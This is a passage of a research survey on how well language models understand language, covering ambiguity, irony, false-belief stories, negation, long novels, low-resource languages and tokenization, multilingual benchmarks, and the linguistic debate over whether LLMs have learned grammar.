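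These rates exaggerate the problem for ordinary users. People probably tend to mean the most obvious reading of their questions, so a system that guesses should do better with them than with simulated users whose intended meanings are spread evenly over all the readings.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ask questions only partly solved the problem. On questions of fact, wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, and GPT-5.4 repeated itself an average of 1.8 times in each. The tuned prompt, which told the model when and how precisely to ask, gave a better balance. Dutta and colleagues based it on mistakes in 600 earlier conversations from the same benchmarks as the final test, so it may help less elsewhere.

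### Instructions revealed over several turns

Users often give their instructions over several messages. Someone might ask for a sales chart, then say it should cover only last year, then ask for it to be split by region. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues divided complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time. Across six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average than when they got the whole instruction at the start. They tended to attempt a full answer too early and then rely on it even after new information arrived.

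The experiment by Dutta and colleagues offers some indirect evidence about a newer model, GPT-5.4. When instructed to ask questions, the model received the details over more turns, but its final accuracy barely fell.

| GPT-5.4 | Average turns | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions of fact | 1.9 → 4.2 | 63.5% → 59.8% |
| Database queries | 1.8 → 3.3 | 66.2% → 61.7% |
| Charts | 1.8 → 2.3 | 69.5% → 70.1% |

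A loss of at most about five points is far smaller than the one Laban and colleagues measured, but the tests are very different. Most of these requests lacked only one or two details, and GPT-5.4 had often asked for them itself. It is still unclear whether the newest models get lost when a user reveals many requirements without being asked.

### Irony and implied meaning

A speaker who says "lovely weather" in a thunderstorm means the opposite. Implied meaning is sometimes less clear. In one AmbiEnt item, someone finds it "difficult to believe" that the writer of a masterpiece was only 23, which could express amazement or real doubt.

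As Keller and Eisenmann report, Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 did better than people on tests of irony and other non-literal language. Critics replied that the items came from published studies and were probably in GPT-4's training data. FrameBench, the test of unstated background described earlier, doesn't have the same weakness to the same degree. Its items were newly written, so the high scores are less likely to come from models having seen them in training, but it doesn't cover sarcasm.

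There is no good evidence of a remaining gap on short, typical examples of irony. Long satire, or irony that depends on knowing the speaker, could still be harder.

By comparison, GPT-4 did badly on AmbiEnt, where nearly half of a sample of the ambiguous items depended on implied meaning. A model can apparently be good at choosing the meaning a speaker most likely intended and still be bad at spelling out the alternatives.

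### What a character believes

A story can also require a reader to track what each character knows. In the standard *false-belief test*, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. The reader has to say where the first character will look for it. The right answer is the old location, because that character doesn't know about the move.

GPT-4 matched people on published versions of the test, which again raised the suspicion of contamination. Keller and Eisenmann describe two later studies that used new material. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write 40 new stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Another group built a wider set of tests about mental states, and GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every task. Memorisation therefore cannot explain all of GPT-4's success, but the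 model had not caught up with adults.

Pi and colleagues attribute models' errors on Tomer Ullman's altered stories, such as the one about the transparent bag of popcorn, to a lack of physical knowledge. In a 2025 study, they removed many of these errors by spelling out what transparency implies. A model that has learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag, so it may not infer that a person looking at one can see the contents.

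Pi and colleagues' result suggests that the models could often infer a character's belief once the text spelled out what the character had seen. The original answers were still wrong, because the story said that the bag was transparent and a competent reader would need no further hint. It is unclear whether the models lacked knowledge about transparent objects or failed to use it, since text about such objects is plentiful. Many newer models are also trained on images, so their answers to Ullman's stories would test whether missing knowledge explains the errors, but how the strongest of them perform is an open question.

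### Negation

A word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and it isn't always clear how much of the sentence the word applies to. "The novel has not been banned in many schools" can mean that few schools have banned it, or that many schools have not banned it.

In a case study by Jang and colleagues, cited in *Does Language Model Understand Language?* (Acharjee, Aich and Ali, 2025), models became much less accurate when the prompts contained a negation. The 2025 paper tested five models on rating how similar two sentences were in meaning, using English and Bengali pairs that differed in negation, tense, voice or the use of words like "must". The best system's rating was within one standard deviation of the average human rating 63% of the time, close to the roughly 68% expected of an individual person if human ratings follow a bell curve.

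The study provides little evidence about negation because its main scores combine all sentence types. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of 62 pairs, so only a few can have involved negation. If the strongest models generally misunderstood "not", it would be obvious in everyday use. Any remaining errors probably involve harder cases, such as several negations in one instruction, but this is an untested guess.

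### Impossible and improbable events

It would be odd for an explorer to give a car a parking ticket, but it is impossible for a brake to do so. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether models give the possible sentence a higher probability. They used open models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, that had been through pretraining only. For each sentence, they varied a single word:

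| "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ..." | Possible? | Related to the topic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| doctor | Yes, and typical | Yes |
| patient | Yes, but unusual | Yes |
| guest | Yes, but unusual | No |
| medication | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No |

The models usually gave sentences about typical events a higher probability than sentences about impossible ones, for example favoring "doctor" over "stamp". They did worst when only the impossible word fit the topic, as with "guest" and "medication". In these comparisons, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The pattern was the same in English and Mandarin.

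A test of the effect of size used Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers saved copies throughout training. On all but the hardest comparison, the models generally improved with training, and the largest finished with the best scores. On the hardest, no model rose above chance, and the larger ones, if anything, got slightly worse during training. Even 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for much larger models.

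The title's claim that predictions "do not reliably differentiate" the two kinds of event is well supported, but this doesn't mean the models believe a medication can discover a cure. Words related to the topic are more likely to appear in a text, so a model trained to predict text should give them higher probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues found that common words also got higher probabilities. People show a similar effect as they read. In an earlier experiment, readers of a story about an art museum expected "waiting in a long painting" more than "waiting in a long toothbrush", although neither makes sense.

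People who stop to judge such sentences do rate the impossible ones as less plausible. The fair comparison would be to ask a model directly whether each event could happen. Michaelov and colleagues avoided direct questions because they were studying prediction, so their results don't show how the strongest post-trained models would answer.

### Claims about whole novels

A reader who finishes a novel can usually tell whether a claim about the plot is true, even if no single passage settles it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai et al., 2024) introduced NoCha, a benchmark that tests models on this ability. Readers of recent novels wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about them, one true and one false. A model received the whole book and judged each claim separately. It got credit only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

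One pair of claims on the NoCha website is about a character in *The Tainted Cup* who examines a key. The true claim is that she cannot work out what type of portal it opens, and the false one is that she can. She cannot because the "key" is really a cure for a poison.

On NoCha, a test that uses pairs of claims about books, GPT-4o got 55.8% of its pairs right, the best result in 2024. Readers of the same books agreed with 97.4% of the labels on single claims. If errors on the two claims in a pair are independent, that corresponds to about 95% of pairs, far above GPT-4o's score. The models averaged 59.8% on pairs that one or two sentences could settle, but 41.6% on those that required the whole book. Popular tests of long texts had missed this weakness because they only required models to find a planted sentence. GPT-4 Turbo did that 100% of the time but got only 40.2% of its NoCha pairs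 right.

*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung et al., 2025) reports that newer models have largely solved NoCha's public sample. That sample consists of classic novels, which are probably in the training data along with many summaries of them, so high scores show little about how well models read unfamiliar books.

PRELUDE is intended to be harder. It has 795 invented backstories for characters in 13 books, and the model has to decide whether each is consistent with the original. For example, a prison scholar in *The Count of Monte Cristo* could have gone to university at 12, since nothing in the book rules it out, but he could not have studied Indian medicine in Goa, because he never shows any knowledge of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.1, compared with 81.7 for people, who judged only a subset of the backstories.

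However, Gemini achieved that score without the text of the book, using what it retained from training. With 40 retrieved passages added, its score fell to 60.7. These figures therefore don't measure how well it reads a novel when given the full text. Some of the answers are also debatable, because a reader might reasonably think that a scholar never had a reason to mention Goa.

In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175 of 176 questions about long fiction correctly when given the right chapter. When different search systems had to find the evidence, its accuracy ranged from 13% to 84%. Claude Opus 4.8 got all 176 right with the chapter, but it had also helped to vet the questions. The strongest models therefore read almost perfectly when one chapter can answer the question, and most of the errors come from search systems finding the wrong text. How well the models would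 do on NoCha's whole-book claims about recent novels is still unknown.

### Language, knowledge, attention or incentives?

Few of the remaining failures look like an inability to understand ordinary sentences, and some come from missing knowledge. In Dutta and colleagues' test, a conversation normally continued until the model's answer fitted the user's intended meaning. GPT-5.4 still got more than a third of the factual questions wrong, and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4 got about two thirds wrong. By that stage the models had mostly interpreted the question correctly but lacked the right answer.

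Missed details are probably a bigger problem in long texts, where a model may fail to connect facts many chapters apart. They may also explain some of the errors on altered false-belief stories, if the model could interpret "transparent" correctly but answered according to the familiar plot.

Incentives are the most plausible explanation for guessing at ambiguous requests. Su and Cardie suggest that post-training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, so models learn to hide their doubts about what a question means. They did not test this. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, provide better evidence, because they changed the reward. One of their examples is a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to list each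 reading together with its answer, using one of two rewards:

ambiguous request: reward = correct answers given / all valid answers

clear request: reward = correct answers given / all answers given

The first reward encourages the model to cover every reading, and the second discourages it from inventing readings that aren't there. The trained model covered more of the valid answers than the comparison methods, which included prompting a model with 235 billion parameters. If a small model can learn this from about a thousand ambiguous examples, the habit of guessing is unlikely to reflect a basic limit on what LLMs can understand. However, the experiment cannot fully separate incentives from ability, because the training may also have taught the model to find readings it would previously have missed.

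The models that made errors about impossible events had not been post-trained, so incentives from post-training cannot explain those errors. They come from predicting text. This is the only failure discussed here with direct evidence that adding parameters did not help, at least up to 12 billion.

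## How well do language models work beyond the major languages?

On a broad recent test of everyday knowledge, at least one model scored 90% or more in all but six of 131 language varieties. In Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria, no model did clearly better than guessing. Most of the world's languages do not appear in that test or in others like it.

### How much text each language has

The 27th edition of Ethnologue, a catalogue of languages, lists 7,164 living languages (*Welcome to the 27th edition*, 2024). *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 100 of them have enough text online to make a real difference to LLM training. About 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, comes from twenty languages.

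The most widely used classification comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much data each has. It uses Wikipedia pages to measure plain text and two dataset catalogues to measure labelled data, which is text with answers or annotations added.

| Class | Data available in 2020 | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
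| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Almost none | Warlpiri, Dahalo | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Some plain text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | A little labelled data | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | Much plain text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4, "Underdogs" | Much plain text, a fair amount of labelled data | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
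| 5, "Winners" | Plenty of both | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The two lowest classes contain 97% of these languages and about a quarter of the speakers. The classification omits more than 4,000 of the languages Ethnologue counts, and most of those presumably have even less data.

Wikipedia is a poor measure of how much text a language has. Cebuano, spoken in the Philippines, is in class 3, but a bot wrote most of its Wikipedia articles. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) proposes using the size of web crawls instead. Zamir and colleagues sorted more than 1,000 written languages into tiers this way. Their lowest tier has at most 5 million words per language, which they consider too little to train an LLM on directly. Low-resource languages have up to 2 billion words, and high-resource languages have more than 100 billion. The number of speakers is only a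 rough guide to a language's tier. Saraiki has millions of speakers but little text online, while Icelandic has a strong web presence despite having few speakers.

### How tokenizers treat other scripts

Languages with little training text also take more computation to process. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and merge sequences that are common in their training data into single tokens. Common English words become one token each. A Hindi character takes three bytes where an English letter takes one, and a tokenizer trained on little Hindi leaves many of those bytes in short tokens, so the text takes more tokens to represent.

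| "I need water" | Bytes | Tokens, GPT-4 | Tokens, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English: I need water | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Hindi: मुझे पानी चाहिए | 41 | about 14 | about 5 |

The Hindi token counts are estimates based on average ratios from *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), which compared translations of the same sentences. Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's. At the same price per token, a Hindi text therefore cost nearly five times as much as its English equivalent with GPT-4, and only about a fifth as much content fitted into the model's input. With GPT-4o, the Hindi text cost 57% more.

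Some other tokenizers are still less efficient than GPT-4o's. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.56 for Bengali with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but 4.5 with the tokenizers of the open models Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Script only partly explains high ratios. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the language with the highest ratio in the study was Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with many accents.

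Shan, spoken mainly in Myanmar, is an extreme case. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that it needed 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3. With the multilingual version of BERT, Shan seemed to need fewer than half as many tokens as English, but this count is probably misleading. *Inherited Weights* (2026) explains that a tokenizer that does not cover a script may replace long stretches of text with a single "unknown" token, which lowers the count by discarding the text.

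### Translated tests and missing annotators

Researchers also know less about how models perform in small languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages. When each dataset is counted once for every language it includes, 56% of the test sets are translations from English. These translations can be worded unnaturally, and they ask about things that matter to English speakers. A model may therefore do well on them and still know little about life where the language is spoken.

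The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task. The 160 least-resourced typically had tests for one to three, most often translation or sentiment classification. Qualified annotators are hard to find for many languages, and only eight of the 51 benchmarks described their annotators.

Sara Rajaee and colleagues found that the languages researchers usually select for testing make LLMs look better at low-resource languages than the models really are. For their paper in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025), they used software to translate tests for four tasks into 198 languages.

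### The multilingual instruction tasks

In 2025, the translation conference WMT added a broader test, with five types of problem in up to 30 languages (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*). No team submitted a valid system, so the organisers ran 20 popular models themselves.

| Problem | Languages | Best model | Its result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
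| Translation | 30 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average rank of 1.02 on automatic metrics |
| Linguistic puzzles | 15 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.3 points out of 100 |
| Open-ended writing | 20, with human ratings in 10 | GPT-4.1 | 6.13 out of 7 |
| Summarising reviews from several languages | 14, with human ratings in 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.05 out of 7 |
| Grading other models' writing | 10 | Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 | Ordered 95% of pairs of models as people did |

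English had no general advantage on the puzzles. Gemini scored 38.3 with English instructions, 40.9 with Korean and 28.8 with Chinese, and Claude 4 did worse in English than in any other language. Kocmi and colleagues note that some of this may be chance. All 15 languages have plenty of text, so the result is weak evidence about languages with less.

In open-ended writing, every model got its lowest ratings for naturalness. GPT-4.1 averaged 6.24 for following instructions but 5.94 for sounding natural. LLM graders were good at ranking models but much less reliable on individual answers, where the best grader agreed with people on only 57% of comparisons. This is a problem for small languages, because human graders are scarce and it is tempting to use LLMs instead.

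WMT's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) was a contest in 24 languages for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The tasks were answering questions about a text, answering open-ended questions and writing summaries. In *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST*, Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026) report official scores for their entry, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Each score is the share of answers to open-ended questions that met the requirements, as decided by a vote of three LLMs.

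| English | Portuguese | German | Turkish | Slovak | Finnish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 91.4 | 86.6 | 80.3 | 65.9 | 55.1 | 47.8 |

These are six of the ten languages the team trained for. The average over all 24 was 62.4, which implies about 54 for the other 14 if each language counts equally. Finnish has far more text than most languages, so a small model can have trouble even with a language that isn't low-resource. But five of the seven teams did better in Finnish, so 47.8 is not the limit for models of this size.

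### Questions written by native speakers

*Global PIQA* (2025) avoids many of the problems with translated tests. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries built it, and native speakers checked every question. One part has 100 questions for each of 136 language varieties. Nearly all of these questions were written directly in the language, and they are often about local food, customs or objects. The other part has 103 questions translated from English into 131 varieties, with native speakers correcting the translations.

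Translation can spoil a question even in this second part. The researchers had to drop one about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the languages have a single verb for both.

A 2026 update added GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The table shows the best score any model achieved in some of the languages where models did worst. Guessing would give 25% on the translated questions, which have four options, and 50% on the local ones, which have two.

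| Language | Translated questions | Local questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% |
| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% |

The best score any model achieved on the translated questions in Ekpeye was 33%. Only six language varieties had a best score below 90%, and English, in which the questions were first written, is almost certainly not one of them, so the gap between English and Ekpeye is probably at least 57 points. Someone guessing would score 33% or more about one time in 20, and many models were tested, so the Ekpeye score is hardly evidence that any of them could read the language. Gemini models had also drafted the translations. Native speakers changed an average of 25 characters per question across all languages, but 274 in Ekpeye.

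In Lingala and Malagasy, by contrast, the best models could evidently read the language, but their scores fell by about 20 points on local questions, even though those are easier to guess. *Global PIQA* attributes the drop to weaker cultural knowledge. Harder questions may also explain some of it, since the local sets vary in difficulty.

The gap is wider for smaller open models. Gemma 4 31B averaged 91.0% on the translated questions in high-resource languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. But a regional average can hide languages that models handle better. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 classified texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, although recognising a topic is much easier than answering a question.

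### Speech, dialects and sign languages

Many languages have plenty of speakers but little writing, so speech recognition could serve people whom text models do not. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents an open system for more than 1,600 languages, over a fifth of the world's total. They include Yanomamö, spoken in the Amazon, and two varieties of Ladin, spoken in the Italian Alps. The number of languages covered does not measure accuracy in each one. Because the system produces text, every language it covers needs a script. If speakers have no agreed spelling, there is no single correct transcript for training or scoring the system.

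*Afri-MCQA* (2026) tests models on spoken questions about African cultures. When models had to give their own answers to questions in the local language, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 82% of the time in Hausa, 79% in Amharic, 57% in Twi and 51% in Oromo. The small open model Gemma 3n 4B scored 17% in Hausa and 9% in Oromo. These scores depend on both recognizing the speech and knowing the culture.

Models can struggle with dialects even when the standard language is well supported. In the 2025 instruction task, models asked to translate into Egyptian Arabic mostly wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the form used in most books and news. Human ratings dropped sharply, but the problem had not shown up in the automatic metrics. When the models wrote summaries in Egyptian Arabic, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 averaged above 5 out of 7. A study in the *Proceedings for the Ninth Workshop on Technologies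 for Machine Translation* (2026) found that several small LLMs struggled to translate between Italian and six regional varieties of Italy, such as Sicilian and Venetian. Further training of one model did not help.

Sign languages have their own grammars and no widely used written form, so systems have to learn from video, and videos with translations are scarce. To get more out of each video, Yasser Hamidullah and colleagues, in the 2025 WMT proceedings, train a system to match a vector for the meaning rather than reproduce the wording of one translation. The vector can come from translations in several languages. This consistently improved an automatic score, with larger gains where data was scarcer. In the same volume, Zifan Jiang and colleagues were still comparing basic ways to evaluate computer-generated signing. Sign language research is therefore at a much earlier stage than work on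 text, and its scores cannot be compared with the results above.

### Is missing data the whole explanation?

The optimistic view is that the methods already work and many languages just lack data. Zamir and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They adapted an existing multilingual model to Chichewa, spoken in Malawi, and to Māori. They machine-translated English educational text into each language and had an LLM clean up both the translations and real text from the web. They then continued pretraining the model on the cleaned text and trained it to follow instructions.

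Adapting a model to one language can damage its performance in others. For example, the changes that helped Sant and colleagues' entry in its target languages lowered its scores elsewhere. Zamir and colleagues limited this damage by combining the parameters of three versions of the model:

merged = base + α (general instruction model − base) + β (language expert − base)

Here α controls how much general instruction-following to add, and β controls how much of the new language to add. The adapted models beat strong multilingual ones by about 12% on average across 12 benchmarks, and versions with 4 billion parameters outperformed a general model with 27 billion. Some of those benchmarks are translated from English, as is much of the added training text, so the gain may be smaller for questions about local life. Still, better data made a large difference without any change to the model's design.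 Commercial developers have seen similar gains in translation.

The pessimistic view is that a method that needs millions of words has not solved language in general, since children learn Ekpeye without a web corpus. For Inuktitut, spoken in northern Canada, Zamir and colleagues built a system that translated each question into English and the answer back into Inuktitut, rather than trying to teach an LLM the language. This was about 14% more accurate than asking the LLM directly, but it only works if someone can first build a good enough translator.

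Languages with little data also have grammatical features that well-resourced languages lack. Joshi and colleagues looked at a database of grammatical features, such as word order and ways of forming negatives. Of 1,139 possible values, 549 occurred in languages of the three lowest classes but in none of the three highest. Success in well-resourced languages is therefore incomplete evidence of how well models handle human language as a whole.

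The puzzles in the 2025 instruction task test more directly whether models can learn from little data. They came from an olympiad in which high-school students had to work out rules of languages such as Hadza and Yanyuwa from a few translated examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 36 points out of 100, while the winning student had scored 79 under human grading. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so the gap may have closed. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can infer a few rules from examples chosen to reveal them, which is far from learning a whole language.

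Missing data seems to explain most of the performance gap for languages like Chichewa and Māori, and developers can probably close much of that gap if they make the effort. They are less likely to close it for the thousands of languages with almost no text. Speakers of those languages would have to write or record far more than they do now, or researchers would have to find methods that learn from much less data.

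## Have language models learned grammar?

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky compared two strings of words, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither makes sense, but English speakers recognise the first as grammatical and the second as a jumble. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. A statistical model would then reject both for the same reason, so he concluded that whether a string is grammatical could not depend on how probable it is.

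As Futrell and Mahowald explain, many linguists concluded that only formal rules operating on structured symbols could describe grammar. They expected experts would have to write those rules, because learning them from text would be hard or impossible. In a 2015 review, Chomsky and his colleagues still held that, without built-in formal structures, statistical methods could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?"

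Chomsky's argument works against models that only count word sequences. If neither "green ideas" nor "ideas green" appears in its training text, such a model has no counts to tell them apart. Borchmann (2025) points out in *Language Models Model Language* that, for such a model, even "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" have nothing in common. A neural network represents similar words with similar vectors, so what it learns from one sentence can carry over to the other. It can learn that words like "green" come before words like "ideas" even if those two words never appear together in its training text.

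Chomsky was right, though, that the probability of a string does not measure its grammaticality. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is 64 times more probable because its words are more common. Researchers therefore compare *minimal pairs*, which differ only in the point of grammar they want to test. A model that has learned how English verbs agree with their subjects should satisfy

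P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet)

A model that used only the last word or two would tend to get this wrong, because "cabinet" is singular. In the results that Futrell and Mahowald present, GPT-2 preferred the right verb every time the subject was plural and 79% of the time when it was singular. People choose the right verb in such sentences 85% of the time.

### The argument against language models

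Futrell and Mahowald's article appeared in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 25 commentaries. In one of the most critical, Johan Bolhuis and three co-authors argue that LLMs are useless for linguistics. Their case has four main premises:

1. Human language is a system inside the mind that builds hierarchical structures, with phrases inside phrases, and these structures determine meaning.
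2. LLMs are probabilistic models of "flattened" strings of words, and they do not form such structures.
3. Children acquire language from little input, whereas LLMs need an enormous amount.
4. The human brain distinguishes possible languages from impossible ones, and LLMs do not.

Elliot Murphy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They accept that LLMs capture statistical regularities in text but deny that the models infer grammar as people do.

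Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that much of this criticism depends on a bad inference, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman". Critics conclude that LLMs cannot model language because LLMs learn from strings and Chomsky showed that string statistics are insufficient. But a system that learns from strings may represent more than strings, just as children who learn from sound can represent more than sounds.

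A *probabilistic grammar* is a simple counterexample. It attaches a probability to each rule. For instance, a noun phrase might be a plain one like "the key" with probability 0.8, or contain a further phrase, as in "the key to the cabinet", with probability 0.2. A tree is one way of building a sentence from the rules, and

P(tree) = product of the probabilities of the rules used

P(sentence) = sum of P(tree) over all trees that give the sentence

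This model assigns probabilities to strings and also gives every sentence a hierarchical structure, so a probabilistic model can be hierarchical. Programs can also learn such grammars from plain strings.

The reply shows only that LLMs could represent hierarchical structure, and experiments are needed to determine whether they do. It also doesn't address the fact that LLMs learn from far more language than any child hears.

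Murphy and colleagues based their conclusion partly on prompts to ChatGPT. In one, they asked for a syntax tree of "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John". Lupyan calls this argument absurd, because a five-year-old uses language well without being able to draw a syntax tree. In another, they wrote that "glart" can mean a group of aliens or the action of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure how to answer. When they tried the prompt on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had wanted, with the caveat that "glart" must take its subject and object in the same way as "please". Futrell and Mahowald admit that they picked an especially fanciful prompt, and one success is weak evidence that a model has learned grammar. But failing at such puzzles is also weak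 evidence that a speaker or a model lacks it.

### Asking models about sentences

Vittoria Dentella and two colleagues ran a more systematic test in 2023. They asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical, and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes".

A later paper gives ten difficult sentences and questions, of which ChatGPT-3.5 got only one right. It wrongly accepted "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until the reader asks what is being compared. People also misjudge some of these sentences at first, though they can usually correct themselves on reflection. Two of the ten items are trick questions about where to bury the survivors of a plane crash, which have little to do with grammar.

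Critics objected that judging grammaticality is a separate skill from using grammar. Dentella, Günther and colleagues responded by testing comprehension in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023). A typical item stated that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. They asked seven LLMs each question three times with free-length answers and three times with one-word answers. They also gave the questions to 400 people, and collected 26,680 responses in total.

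The table shows the accuracy that their statistical analysis implies for a typical person and a typical model on an average item.

| | Free-length answer | One-word answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical person | 96% | 95% |
| Typical model | 44% | 69% |

The seven models together did no better than chance, but their scores varied a lot. Bard was below chance, Falcon and Llama 2 got 66% right, and ChatGPT-4 got 83%. The models were also inconsistent when asked the same question three times. Bard gave the same answer every time on 66% of items and Falcon, the most stable, on 83%. Random yes-or-no answers would match all three times on 25% of items.

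Dentella and colleagues suggest that LLMs lack a "compositional operator", a mechanism for combining the meanings of words according to grammar. Their evidence for a gap between people and the seven models they tested is good, but it doesn't support this explanation very well. All seven are transformers, so something missing from the basic design cannot explain why ChatGPT-4 did so much better than Bard. The strongest model tested is several generations old, and some test items are debatable. After "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", the official answer to "was Molly kissed?" is no, but some people take kissing to be mutual.

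### Comparing probabilities

Jennifer Hu and colleagues, including Lupyan and Mahowald, found the opposite in 2024. They used *surprisal*, which is −log P, the quantity developers minimise in pretraining. A model with the right grammar should assign higher surprisal to the ungrammatical member of a minimal pair. By this measure, they found that language models matched human judgments on key constructions.

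Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests something different from measuring the probabilities it assigns. To answer, the model has to interpret the word "grammatical", apply the idea to the sentence and put the result into words. A model that tends to say "yes" will give that answer for ungrammatical sentences even when it assigns them low probabilities. Comparing probabilities avoids these problems and relies on what the model learned to do in pretraining.

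Lupyan reports that surprisal reflects grammaticality in *base models*, which have only been through pretraining, but that these models seem unable to judge grammaticality when asked. In preliminary tests by Lupyan's group, they could write implausible sentences, such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggled to write ungrammatical ones. The ability to separate grammar from meaning appeared after further training on a small set of instructions that contained no grammaticality judgments, so the training probably gave the models access to knowledge they already had.

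Probability comparisons are also an easier test. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability by any margin, and guessing would be right half the time. Even a model that only counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a standard collection of minimal pairs. The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the disagreement, however, since Hu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was better than people at explicitly judging sentences by the norms of standard English.

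LLMs can now also write grammatical sentences that make little sense, like Chomsky's example. In an informal experiment by Lupyan's group, people and GPT-5 tried to write grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible. GPT-5's sentences, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", were about as meaningless as the human ones.

Most of this evidence comes from English. Bjarki Ármannsson and colleagues tested a common Icelandic pattern in which an adjective has to match the gender of the right noun. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best LLM was 57% accurate, and nearly all the others did worse than chance, often matching the adjective to the wrong noun. Icelandic children appear to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words, while the largest online corpus of Icelandic has about 2.6 billion.

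This is among the best evidence that strong models can miss a basic rule of grammar, though it covers models from 2024. The test used a judgment task, so some models may have learned more grammar than their answers showed. Futrell and Mahowald accept that the failure is a real shortcoming. But they would be surprised if neural networks could learn English but could not, even in principle, learn other languages, since children learn all languages at roughly the same pace.

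### Patterns missing from the training text

High scores could still come from memorised word patterns. One critic has argued that LLMs are really "corpus models", which only give researchers a way to explore the training text. *Modelling Language* (2024) replies by contrasting LLMs with JPEG files. A JPEG is meant to reproduce one particular image, whereas developers train LLMs to predict text that is not in their training data, which rewards finding the rules behind the text.

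Kabir Ahuja and colleagues tested this directly. They trained models on English-like text in which the subject always stood right next to its verb. The training text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets", but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Two rules fit this text equally well:

- The verb agrees with its subject.
- The verb agrees with the nearest noun before it.

The models then had to choose between "The key to the cabinets is" and "The key to the cabinets are". They preferred "is", as people do. The training text contained no examples of this arrangement, so the models could not have copied it and must have had some tendency to generalise by structure.

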